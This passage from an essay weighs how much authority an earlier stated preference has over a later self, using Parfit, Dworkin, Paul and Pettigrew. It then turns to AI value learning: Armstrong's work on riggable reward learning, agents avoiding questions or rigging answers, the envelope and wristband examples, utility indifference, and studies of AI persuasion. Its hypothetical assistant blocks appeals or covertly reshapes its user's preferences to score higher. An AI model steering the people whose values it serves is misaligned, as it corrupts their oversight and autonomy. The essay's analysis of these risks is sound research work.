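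Random wavering can't explain a rise of this size, because it would distort each poll by about the same amount. A long series of polls is a better guide to whether opinion has really changed than one person's answers over a fortnight. But, like the churchgoing averages in Wright and colleagues' panels, it shows only the net change. To count how many people changed their minds, researchers must follow the same people and ask each of them more than once at every stage to find out how much they waver.

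## What authority a stated preference has over a later self

Suppose Ruth is 50 and a firm offers her a department to run. She wants the job, has wanted one like it for three years, and says so however the assistant phrases the question, so her preference is stable. But at 30, she told the assistant to turn such offers down. Whether it should follow the old instruction or the new wish depends on why the instruction had authority.

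### Two reasons to do as someone says

Ruth's words may have evidential authority, meaning that they count because they are good evidence. She has lived with her own temper and tastes for decades, so if she predicts that management would make her miserable, she may well be right. A weather forecast has the same kind of authority, which passes to any better forecaster. If a statistical model predicted Ruth's satisfaction at work better than she could, an assistant that considered only evidential authority would consult the model instead of her.

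Her words may also count because the matter is hers to decide. This autonomy-based authority doesn't come from forecasting well. Her brother might be a better judge of which men would make her happy, but that doesn't entitle him to choose her husband, and her marriage is valid even if she chooses badly.

Kőszegi and Rabin point out in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* that a person's choices don't show whether she would be better off with fewer options. She might be happier if the only snack in the house were an apple, yet never throw out the candy, because that would mean admitting she can't resist it. So if Ruth refused to bind herself, that wouldn't prove that binding would be bad for her.

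Kőszegi and Rabin also show how a known mistake can make choices more informative. Suppose a coin has come up heads three times, and a woman accepts lower stakes in order to bet on tails. She evidently thinks tails is due. She then chooses between two gambles on the next flip. The first pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. The second pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. If she takes the first, she gives up a piece of fruit to get oranges on tails, the side she expects. An observer who knows about her mistake can conclude that she prefers oranges.

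### The argument from misprediction

The evidence that people foresee their later wants poorly suggests an argument against Ruth's old instruction:

1. Her instruction about her life at 50 has authority because it indicates what will be good for her then.
2. It indicates this only as far as she could predict at 30 what she would want at 50.
3. People predict such things poorly, and they err towards what they want now.
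4. So her instruction is a weak indication of what will be good for her at 50.
5. So it has little authority over how the assistant should treat her at 50.

Premise 3 has decent support over short periods, and experience doesn't always correct the error. Kőszegi and Rabin describe an experiment in which long-term heroin addicts said how much they would pay to receive a dose of a heroin substitute at a set future time. Those who had just had a dose offered significantly less than those who were craving one, although all of them knew craving well. Applying the premise to a period of twenty years is mostly extrapolation.

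If the premises are true, 4 follows, but it is weaker than it sounds. A prediction that errs in a known direction can be corrected. Solving the projection-bias formula for the true later value, with $\alpha$ again the pull of present tastes, gives

$$u(c,s) = \frac{\tilde u(c,s \mid s') - \alpha\,u(c,s')}{1-\alpha}$$

In the earlier example, Ruth at 30 scored site work at 8 and management at 3, and predicted that at 50 she would score them 6 and 5. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5, the formula gives 4 for site work and 7 for management, which reverses her ranking, as does any $\alpha$ above 0.2. The snack experiment suggested higher values than 0.2, although nobody has measured $\alpha$ over decades. An assistant that trusted the formula would use Ruth's own predictions to reject her conclusion about management.

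The step to 5 has a bigger gap. It follows only if evidence is the sole source of authority, as premise 1 assumes. If Ruth's instruction also counts because her working life is hers to decide, the argument needs something further, such as:

6. A person's right to settle a matter in advance depends on how well she predicts her feelings about the result.

It is hard to believe that a decision is void whenever the person who made it was wrong about how they would feel. People marry, emigrate and join the army on poor forecasts of their feelings, and other people don't usually treat these decisions as void. It is plausible, though, that a mistake can undo a decision that rested on it. If a patient agrees to an amputation because the surgeon has wrongly told her that her leg is gangrenous, she hasn't really authorised it.

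Some of Ruth's instructions rested on forecasts and others did not. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, distinguishes attitudes that are conditional on their own persistence from attitudes that aren't. Many people want to be married only if they will go on wanting it. Personal ideals usually don't have this condition. Someone who wants to be honest in ten years, for example, wants this even if she will have stopped caring about honesty by then.

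Ruth's instruction about jobs was probably conditional. She wanted to avoid management because she expected to hate it, and at 50 she doesn't. The instruction rested on a mistake, and she is now competent to decide for herself, so the assistant should let her take the job. Her instruction about mosquito nets was different if she meant it as an ideal. She wanted the money to go there even if she lost interest, so the instruction didn't depend on a forecast. The medical directive could be either kind. If she refused treatment because she expected to be miserable when dependent on others, the evidence that healthy people overrate such misery counts against the directive. If she thinks a life of dependence would betray what she stands for, however pleasant it turned out to be, that evidence is irrelevant. The assistant could have asked her at 30 whether she would still want it to refuse treatment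 if she turned out not to mind being dependent.

### The nobleman who expects to change

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants. He correctly foresees that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man who asks as someone other than the husband she made the promise to.

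In middle age he asks his wife to revoke the document. He can't argue that his younger self mispredicted what he would value, because he foresaw this change and signed the document to guard against it. If she still has reason to uphold it, that must be because the young man was entitled to decide. Parfit holds that a person is connected to his later self by such things as memories, intentions and character, and that these connections vary in degree. When they are weak enough, he thinks, it is natural to speak of an earlier self and a later one. The wife may then feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he is no longer there to do it.

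The middle-aged man can reasonably reply that he is sane, owns the estates, and will have to live with the result. Suppose the values were reversed, so that a young man who despises the peasants signs a document barring him from ever giving them land, and at 45 he becomes ashamed of it. Few people would admire his wife for holding him to it. This suggests that much of the sympathy for Parfit's young nobleman comes from approving of the gift, and that his authority over his later self contributes less than it first seems to. A defender of that authority can answer that the wife is under an obligation in both cases, but that in the reversed case the harm to the peasants outweighs it. That position is consistent, but it makes the earlier self's authority one consideration among several.

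*Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) also asks whether autonomy belongs to the whole person or to each of the successive selves that make up the person. If it belongs to each self, the nobleman reduces a later self's autonomy by removing an option that self would have chosen. If it belongs to the whole person, he may be governing his own life. In Pettigrew's everyday version, someone installs an app that will cut off social media after five minutes. Most people don't object to that, perhaps because the temptation passes within half an hour and he is glad of the app afterwards. The nobleman's change lasts, and he never becomes glad of the document. Pettigrew also objects to the general policy of adopting the plan one now likes best and following it to the letter. If a plan covered a whole life, acting on any new preference that conflicted with it would count as irrational, and he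 doesn't see why "the dead hand of the past" should have so tight a grip.

Ruth's assistant is in the same position as the wife when it comes to the nets. At 50, Ruth may say that she has come to care about her town and wants the money to go there instead. Her younger self did mean to bind her, but a competent woman of 50 has at least as good a claim to decide about her own income. If she had wanted a firmer commitment at 30, she could have given the money away outright, or made a binding promise to the charity, which would have given somebody else a claim to it.

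### Margo

Unlike the nobleman, who can argue back, a person with dementia may be unable to consider the earlier decision at all. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses such a patient, Margo, a real woman in her mid-fifties with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had written about. She painted the same picture every day and read mysteries, although her place in the book jumped about at random. The student thought her one of the happiest people he had ever met. Dworkin supposes that years earlier, when fully competent, she had signed a document asking doctors not to treat any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

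Dworkin distinguishes two views of why autonomy matters, which correspond closely to the two grounds of authority. On the evidentiary view, we respect people's decisions because they usually know their own interests best. This gives little support to Margo's document, since she signed it without knowing what her life with dementia would be like. He prefers the integrity view, on which autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. He also distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or a painting, from critical interests, which concern what the person believes makes their life good as a whole. Margo still has experiential interests, but he thinks she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so the last decision she made with that capacity still stands, and treating her would violate her autonomy.

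The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser answered Dworkin in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She argues that people who sign advance directives often know little about dementia, and that by the time they could learn more, they can no longer revise what they signed. She doubts that most people plan their lives as a coherent whole as fully as Dworkin's theory requires. She also suggests, following Parfit, that Margo may be too weakly connected to the woman who signed for the document to govern her care. Dresser would give far more weight to the patient's present experience, including Margo's enjoyment of her life.

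Dresser's point about ignorance is the argument from misprediction, and it applies only to some signers. If Margo signed because she mistakenly expected to be frightened and unhappy, the document loses much of its force on either ground. But suppose she had nursed dementia patients for twenty years, knew that many were content, and signed because she didn't want her life to end that way even if she were content. Better information would not have changed her mind. Dworkin's strongest reply is therefore that Dresser has found a reason to inform people properly before they sign, not a reason to ignore the wishes of those who already understood.

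When the signer was well informed, the dispute is about whether her authority extends over someone who can no longer share her convictions but can still enjoy being alive. Dworkin's case is weaker here than his theory makes it look. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska has argued that many people with dementia can still value things, meaning that they care whether they live up to a standard, long after they have lost their grasp of their lives as a whole. If Margo can do this, her later wishes are more than a report of how she feels, and her earlier decision isn't clearly the last one that counts. If she can't, Dworkin has the better argument about autonomy, but that doesn't show that a doctor must let a happy patient die of something curable, and Dworkin grants that there might be other reasons to treat her.

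Ruth's directive covers a time when she cannot speak for herself. It has a stronger claim than Margo's if Ruth keeps reviewing it, because most people's wishes about treatment stay fairly stable and she can revise it for as long as she is competent. A directive she signed at 30 and never looked at again is closer to the kind Dresser worries about.

### Experiences that change the person who has them

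L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) contains a more radical version of premise 3. Paul argues that some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned any other way, and that some also change her core preferences. Having a first child typically does both, and going to war or gaining a new sense may too. A person would usually choose by imagining herself living each possible life and comparing how much she would value them, but Paul says this method fails for such experiences. Ruth can't imagine what being a parent will be like for her, so she can't assign it the value she would need to work out which option has the higher expected utility.

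Several philosophers reply that a person can learn the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Someone who has never been tortured knows that torture is very bad. Ruth can ask parents how much they value their lives, including parents who were like her before they had children. Paul answers that averages from such reports are too coarse to show how parenthood will be for a particular person. She also thinks that a choice based on statistics alone isn't authentic, because the chooser hasn't grasped what the experience she is choosing is like.

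Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli reply instead that people can often decide without knowing the unknown value. Suppose Ruth gives 40% of the weight to what her partner wants, 35% to money and 25% to what parenthood would feel like. Her partner wants a child, and money favours neither option, so each gets half its weight. Even if the experience counted entirely against having a child, that option would score $0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575$, and staying childless would score $0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425$. This works as long as the unknown part carries little enough weight. It is less reassuring if becoming a parent would also change the weights, although Reuter and Messerli found that parents and non-parents gave fairly similar ones.

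Paul's solution is for Ruth to ask whether she wants to discover what it is like to be a parent and who she would become. Critics have pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with Paul's demand for authenticity, since people can't imagine from the inside what they have yet to discover. But Paul leaves these choices to the people making them, not to whoever has the best data on parents, even though she thinks people lack even roughly reliable evidence about what the choices will be worth to them. One can therefore accept an extreme form of the misprediction premise and still keep autonomy-based authority.

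### Present, later or all of them

Suppose Ruth at 30 can score the options anyway. She is happy with her life and would rather stay childless, but she knows she would come to love a child if she had one. In each row, the later self is the person Ruth would become after making that choice, and she scores the life she then leads.

| | Present self | Later self |
|---|---|---|
| Staying childless | 8 | 7 |
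| Having a child | 4 | 9 |

Some decision theorists hold that Ruth should act on her present scores, which favour staying childless by 8 to 4. On this view, choosing rationally means pursuing the aims one has, and it isn't irrational to leave aside aims one doesn't have yet. The rule is clear enough for Ruth while she is choosing, but it is less useful to an assistant that serves her for thirty years, because it always favours the aims she has at the time. Ruth can rationally sign an instruction at 30 and rationally cancel it at 50, and the rule doesn't settle whether the assistant should obey the younger Ruth or the older one.

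If Ruth follows her later self's preferences, she should have the child, by 9 to 7. This fits the idea that people should choose what they will be glad of, but it gives no weight to her convictions at 30. The same rule would require her to join a cult if she knew that members came to love it more than she would ever love her life outside.

Ruth might try to escape the conflict by asking which set of preferences she would prefer to have. Pettigrew objects that preferences about preferences tend to change along with the rest, so as a parent Ruth would prefer to be someone who wants her child. He adds that it is unclear why such preferences should take priority, since a person could equally well resolve the conflict by giving them up.

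Pettigrew prefers to weigh all the selves. He treats a person as a group of successive selves, and whichever one is in charge should decide using a weighted average of everyone's utilities. Let $w$ be the weight of Ruth's present self and $1-w$ the weight of the later one. Then the two options score

$$\text{childless: } 8w + 7(1-w) = 7 + w \qquad\qquad \text{child: } 4w + 9(1-w) = 9 - 5w$$

The two options score equally when $w = 1/3$. She should stay childless if her present self has more than a third of the weight, and have the child if it has less. With equal weights, staying childless scores 7.5 and having the child scores 6.5. If her present self has a quarter of the weight, staying childless scores 7.25 and having the child scores 7.75.

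The answer depends on $w$, and Pettigrew doesn't claim to say what $w$ should be. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the Cardiff University blog Open for Debate, he explains that he developed the view after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. He thinks the present self has a duty to give later selves' values some weight, because its decisions affect them, but may give its own values a bit more. It may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it. These duties leave a wide range of permissible weights.

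Counting past selves can change the result. Suppose Ruth at 20 longed for a family and would have scored staying childless 2 and having a child 9. If the past, present and later selves get weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, having a child wins by 7.0 to 6.9. If the past self is left out and the other two weights keep the same proportion, staying childless wins. It seems odd that a wish Ruth gave up years ago should decide the matter, unless she owes something to her younger self.

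In his 2019 book, he also proposes giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to the present ones, so the two later selves may get different weights. If Ruth's present self has a weight of 0.3 for both options, having a child wins by 7.5 to 7.3. If her present self instead has a weight of 0.5 when weighed against the parent she would become, who shares fewer of her values, having a child falls to 6.5 and staying childless wins with 7.3.

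All of this assumes that a 9 from the parent means the same as a 9 would from Ruth today. If parents simply use higher numbers, and the parent's 9 should be read as a 7, then having a child scores $7 - 3w$ and loses whenever Ruth's present self has any weight. The same doubt applies to the dialysis patients' ratings.

Averaging also obscures what kind of authority the present self has. If Ruth's scores at 30 count only as evidence of how good her later life will be, they should count for nothing once the later scores are known. If they count because the choice is hers, it isn't obvious why her later selves' scores should be able to outweigh them. Pettigrew instead justifies averaging by a duty of fairness between the selves, which might be right but doesn't follow from either of the other reasons for counting her scores.

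### Bykvist on unstable standards

Bykvist asks more narrowly what makes one life better than another for a person when her preferences depend on which life she leads. In one of his examples, you choose between teaching philosophy in Oxford and playing the fiddle in Sweden, and you would come to prefer whichever life you chose. If your actual future preferences determine which life is best for you, the philosopher's life is best only if you become a philosopher. You would have to know what you were going to do before you could work out what to do, and by then there would be no point in deliberating. In his other example, you choose whether to marry, and you would come to prefer the option you didn't choose.

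The trouble goes deeper than finding a vantage point. Two principles look natural to anyone who thinks that well-being depends on what people want. First, a life is good for you if and only if you would favour it while leading it. Second, if you would prefer life A to life B whichever of them you led, then A is better for you. Bykvist shows that they conflict. Positive numbers in this table mean that you favour a life, and zero means that you feel neutral about it:

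| | Attitude to life A | Attitude to life B |
|---|---|---|
| If you lead A | 0 | −2 |
| If you lead B | 8 | 6 |

In each row, A scores higher than B, so by the second principle A is better for you. But you would favour B while leading it and be indifferent to A while leading it. By the first principle, B is good for you and A isn't, so A can't be better for you.

Bykvist gives up the second principle, which can also rank A above B, B above C and C above A, even when your preferences within each life are consistent. He says we should compare two lives by how much you would favour each while leading it, which here means comparing the 0 for A with the 6 for B. B is therefore better for you, although you would rank A higher whichever you led. On his view, how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to how good it is. If you would regret missing A so badly that it spoiled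 B, your attitude to B as a whole should already reflect that.

Applied to Ruth, this gives the same answer as following the later self, 9 against 7. But it is an account of what is good for her, so it bears on the evidential ground. On this account, her statement at 30 should be evidence of how she would feel about each life while living it. The account leaves open who may choose between those lives. Bykvist simplifies by assuming that a person's attitude to her life stays the same throughout it, so he doesn't deal with Ruth wanting one thing at 30 and another at 50. He also counts only preferences that are already rational, autonomous and authentic.

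### When the later scores are open

So far the later scores have been settled. If they are merely unknown, Ruth can average over the possibilities. Suppose three-quarters of parents who once resembled her score their lives at 10 and the rest at 6. The average is 9, which she can use in the same calculation as before.

Now suppose that nothing yet settles what she would come to value as a parent. She would rate her life 9 if she stayed close to her friends and her work, and 5 if she drifted away from both. Which happens depends mainly on the invitations and messages that the assistant lets through. If $q$ is the chance that she stays close, and her present self gets a weight of one quarter, having a child scores $4.75 + 3q$. Staying childless still scores 7.25, so she should have the child only if $q$ is above five-sixths. But $q$ is largely up to the assistant, as with the town's appeals.

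A defender of weighting can reply that the list of options was too short and should include the assistant's conduct, so that "have a child and keep her friends close" is one option and "have a child and let them go" is another. Each option then has a definite later score. The reply works quite well in this example, since it counts against letting her friends drift away.

But the longer list includes other options, such as the assistant covertly turning Ruth into someone who adores whatever life she has. At 30 she would score this at 0, and afterwards at 10. If her present self has a weight of 0.1, the manipulation scores 9.0, honestly choosing to have a child scores 8.5, and a childless life scores 7.1. The manipulation scores higher than the honest choice whenever that weight is below 0.2, and it is disturbing that the result depends on a weight nobody knows how to set.

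Asking Ruth afterwards wouldn't help. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler have defended nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented, on the condition that the people nudged approve by their own judgement. Pettigrew, drawing on work by Paul and Sunstein, describes a man who is firmly opposed to adopting a child. His government pushes him into it with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He comes to love the child, and when officials reveal what they did, he is glad they did it. His approval meets the condition, but it can't justify the pressure that produced it, and the government has plainly not respected his autonomy.

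Most people would rule out covert manipulation however the different selves scored it. That seems right, but the reason is how the manipulation changes the person, which the scores don't reflect. Bykvist's account has the same gap, since he counts only autonomous and authentic preferences and leaves it to others to say which those are. Weighting and Bykvist's comparison both require knowing which later selves are eligible to score the options, so when the assistant's conduct determines which later self will exist, someone has to settle eligibility first.

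If Ruth had no preference at 30 about her giving at 55, her instruction to ignore other appeals could not have been evidence of one. It can still have autonomy-based authority, as a decision about who may try to influence her. She was entitled to make that decision, and she is equally entitled to reverse it at 45 by asking to see the appeals. If she never asks, the assistant can keep blocking them because she told it to, but it can't cite her contentment with the nets as proof that blocking them was right.

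## When the system that learns values can also change them

Ruth's assistant is supposed to learn what she wants, but it can also influence what she wants by choosing which appeals reach her. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on this problem at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, saw a dilemma. If people's future values depend on contingent facts, such as whom they meet and what they read, a capable system can arrange those facts and thereby choose the values it will serve. If designers leave those facts out, the values are underdetermined and the system has nothing definite to serve.

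*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates the first half with a machine that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It gives even odds to two views of morality, that cakes are good and that deaths are good. It can ask its programmers which is right, and it can predict that they will say cakes. If it asks, it will bake a cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its odds stay even, and causing three deaths has an expected score of $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection, because the machine's present values influence which values it ends up with. The problem arises because the machine changes its odds only when it hears the answer, even if it can already predict it, whereas a sensible person who was sure her doctor would tell her to stop drinking would already have a reason to stop.

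### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a reward function while already acting on it. A complete history, $h_n$, records the system's $n$ actions and what it observed after each one. Given a complete history, a learning process $\rho$ assigns each reward function $R$ a probability, $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$. In one history, Ruth's assistant lets the town's appeals through and she says at 55 that she prefers the town. A process that accepts what she says gives the town's reward function a probability of 1.

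Let $\mu$ be an environment, which here means a full account of how the world, including Ruth, would respond to anything the system does. The system starts with probabilities $\xi$ over possible environments and follows a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions. A learning process is uninfluenceable if some rule $\eta$ links environments to reward functions so that, for every $R$ and $h_n$,

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

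The right reward function depends only on which environment the system is in. The system's actions can help it learn which environment that is, but they can't change which reward function is right.

Being unriggable is a weaker property. Let $e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\,R$ be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities at the end of a history. The process is unriggable if, from any point $h_m$ along the way, the expected average

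$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy. The system may expect to learn a lot, but it can't push the expected conclusion in either direction. The cake machine's process is riggable, because asking would move the probability of "cakes are good" from 0.5 to 1, and the machine can foresee this.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The paper also proves a partial converse. If we can enlarge the set of possible environments, we can replace any unriggable process with an uninfluenceable one that has the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same best policy. The replacement may need odd reward functions, such as one and a half times one candidate minus half of another.

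A chess example shows why the weaker property isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether the system plays white or black, and the system gets a reward if it wins. Before the toss, it can flip a switch to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Whether or not it flips the switch, it has an even chance of ending up with the reward function that favours white, so the process is unriggable. But the system still flips the switch, because losing at chess is easier than winning.

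### Asking a parent

In the paper's main example, a child decides between banking and medicine by asking a parent. The experiments put this on a small grid. An agent that has learned it should be a banker gets 10 for reaching a pile of money, and one that has learned it should be a doctor gets 1 for reaching a stethoscope. Each move subtracts 0.1. The father is one square away, and the mother is two squares away in the other direction. Each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other.

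The standard agent asks the father, because he is closer. It reaches its goal in three moves and scores 9.7 or 0.7, for an average of 5.2. Asking the mother takes five moves in all and averages 5.0. But the experimenters count the mother's answer as the correct one. The parents disagree half the time, and the standard agent then collects the wrong object and truly earns −0.3. Its average true reward is

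$$\frac{9.7 + 0.7 - 0.3 - 0.3}{4} = 2.45$$

An agent that goes by the mother's answer has a lower nominal score, 5.0, but its true score is also 5.0. The standard agent's learning process is unriggable because both parents are equally likely to say "banker". The process is still influenceable because, when the parents disagree, the career the agent learns depends on which parent it asks.

The figure of 2.45 depends on the experimenters' choice of default policy. They chose "go to the mother", which made the mother's answer correct, though nothing else about the grid makes either parent the better authority. If they had chosen "go to the father", the standard agent would have actually earned 5.2.

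The agent behaves more strangely if it can predict that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", because it can then choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. It walks to the mother, hears "banker", and goes back for the money, scoring 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 0.4 more under either the banker's or the doctor's reward function. But an agent that asks nobody still considers the two careers equally likely, so the direct route has a nominal score of only 4.9.

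Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if another policy is sure to do better under every candidate reward function. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. They also show that for any riggable process, some set of candidate reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty, even if the structure of the learning stayed the same. Whether a riggable process has this effect depends on the candidate reward functions.

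The same could happen to Ruth. Suppose her assistant can score 10 if she prefers nets, because that preference is easy to serve, but only 1 if she prefers the town, because local projects are hard to find. If it blocks the town's letters, she will prefer nets, but she will also miss some news she would have enjoyed, which lowers the score by 1 under either reward function. An assistant that maximises its score will block the letters, because doing so scores 9 rather than 1. Whichever reward function is right, it gives up a point to control what it learns.

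### What the definition requires

Uninfluenceable learning would remove that incentive, but it needs a background fact for the system to learn. Suppose the assistant is certain that it is in an environment $\mu$ where Ruth will prefer the town if the appeals get through and nets if they don't. If the process accepts what she says at 55, $P(R_{\text{town}} \mid \eta, \mu)$ must equal 1 to match the history with the appeals and 0 to match the history without them. No rule $\eta$ can satisfy both, so this process is influenceable. Better knowledge of Ruth wouldn't help, because $\mu$ already includes everything about how she would respond.

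The assistant can't change what Ruth would say under each policy, but, as with Molina's truths about free choices, that doesn't settle which answer counts, so the designers have to stipulate a rule. They could link $\mu$ to the town, to nets, or to even odds on both, and any of these rules would make the process uninfluenceable.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot at a concert that is supposed to give wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink, and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. The robot gives everybody a wristband, because the reward for serving extra drinks far outweighs the small risk that a human will check someone's age and penalise it. The remedy is to reward the robot for serving people who would have a wristband if it had always checked their ID. This works because the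 customers already have ages when they arrive. If the preference about giving that Ruth will have at 55 is still unformed when she is 30, there is nothing comparable to check at that point.

### What Ruth would have said

The same kind of remedy is the main candidate for a stipulated fact. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a system told to maximise whatever reward function will be in an envelope in an hour. The system can write its own reward function and put it in the envelope. If it is told instead to maximise the reward function that would have been there had it never been switched on, it gains nothing by doing this, because its own note is no evidence of what the envelope would have contained. The designers of Ruth's assistant could likewise choose a default policy and have the assistant serve the preference she would have formed under that policy.

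*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares this with assuming a hidden true reward function and treating everything the person says as evidence about it. The designer then has to specify how the evidence relates to the hidden function, because nobody observes the function and so no data can reveal the relation. A counterfactual is easier to estimate if the person's reactions follow the same stable causes in the actual and counterfactual cases. The hidden-function approach has a further defect when a preference is unformed, because it would produce an estimate of Ruth's true view on giving at 55 even if she had no such view.

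Someone using the counterfactual approach still has to choose the default, and a default that passes on the town's appeals gives a different answer from one that blocks them. Switching the assistant off may not be a neutral default, because her preference might then depend on which charity had the larger mailing budget. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, also measures the shift against a baseline policy. It holds that the right baseline depends on cultural and developmental context, and that minimal intervention is appropriate only in some cases.

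The counterfactual becomes less relevant over time. Ruth with the assistant and Ruth without it would be nearly the same person after a week, but after 25 years they might have different jobs, friends and children. It is hard to see why one woman's wishes should then decide how the other's money is used.

The approach also limits the real Ruth's control over the assistant. Suppose that at 45 she reads a book the assistant found for her and decides to support the town. If the default policy would never have found the book, the assistant would go on serving the preferences she would have had without reading it. Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that this method is useless if people are to have actual control over the system. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore face a conflict between protecting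 Ruth's preferences from the assistant and letting her correct it. The counterfactual is easiest to defend over short periods, when it would seldom override a considered change of mind.

### Making the system indifferent

Armstrong's 2015 paper has an earlier proposal that leaves the person in control. It lets the system's values change on a signal but compensates the system so that it has nothing to gain or lose. Suppose the assistant follows a utility function $u$, which favours nets, and Ruth tells it to switch to $v$, which favours the town. Leaving out a constant from any earlier changes, its new utility function is

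$$U = v - E(v \mid u \to v) + E(u \mid u \to u)$$

The middle term subtracts what the assistant expects to score under $v$ after the switch. The last term adds what it would have expected under $u$ if the signal had failed to get through, which the set-up assumes has a tiny probability. If the assistant expects 10 from serving nets and 1 from serving the town, after the switch it expects $1 - 1 + 10 = 10$. It also expects 10 without the switch, so it has no reason to block or provoke Ruth's instruction.

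Armstrong acknowledges that this indifference has drawbacks. The system will give up anything it might value later for a tiny gain by its present values. The day before Ruth switches, the assistant might commit all her future income to nets. It also has no motive to maintain whatever allows her to update its values.

Indifference removes the assistant's motive for steering Ruth's unformed preferences, but the assistant may still steer them by accident. If it blocks the town's letters just to keep her inbox short, she will still end up preferring nets. The formula also has no term for the change in Ruth herself, which the DR-MDP, the model that Carroll and colleagues use, does represent.

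### How much AI systems move people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of three recent experimental projects, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers held the AI to human typing speed and message length, which reduced the checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

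In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of this wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 2,782 rated the policies a second time, typically ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one.

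None of these results shows that anyone's values changed. Someone who hears 37 claims about a policy may change her mind about what it would do and still want the same things as before. A person who gives 50 pence after learning what it buys may already have cared about children.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, claim something closer to a change in values. They had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate, on a nine-point scale, the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Among people it pushed towards strictness, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 two weeks later. Among those it pushed towards leniency, the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Ratings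 of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot didn't change significantly.

The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer again. The neutral condition wouldn't necessarily reveal this drift, because its average combined high and low ratings. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. Even so, they measured verdicts on particular acts, and a person can judge one manager more leniently without valuing fairness any less. People's views on how severely to punish those acts also changed much less consistently than their verdicts did.

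In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values directly with Schwartz's questionnaire. In each of three rounds, 200 American adults advised someone facing a real dilemma between personal and social interests, then rated their own values. In the second round, most of them first talked the dilemma over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to help people reason and never to recommend an action or advocate a value. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary.

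Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a model shifted towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale ($d$ = 0.37 to 0.51), mostly because they gave more weight to self-enhancement values such as achievement and power. By the next round, the difference was close to zero. The conversations took almost four minutes longer than the reading, so longer thought may explain part of the shift. Rahman and colleagues interpret the shift as a change in which values were active during a judgement, and think people's underlying priorities did not change.

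These experiments therefore provide good evidence that AI systems can change opinions, some evidence that they can change moral verdicts for two weeks, and no evidence of a lasting change in basic values. But each experiment tested only one or a few short conversations, while Ruth's assistant would have decades. The temporary shift in values also complicates the remedies above, because the models produced it without being told to persuade, so an indifferent assistant could do the same.

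A temporary shift can have lasting results if the system records an answer before the shift fades. An assistant that updates its view of Ruth straight after talking to her can manipulate the result far more than one that waits. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, roughly 85% of the effect had faded after about ten months. Waiting helps less if the conversation leads her to do something in the meantime. If it persuades her to join the board of the town library, the people she meets there may reinforce her new preference long after the effect of the assistant's arguments has faded.

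## Eight objectives for an assistant whose user changes

The standard model of an agent that takes one action after another is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a single reward function, so it can't represent a change in how Ruth scores the same events. Carroll and colleagues extended it into the Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), in which the person's reward function can change and the AI can influence that change. They then compared eight answers to the question of what the AI should try to maximise.

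### The parts of the model

A DR-MDP has five parts:

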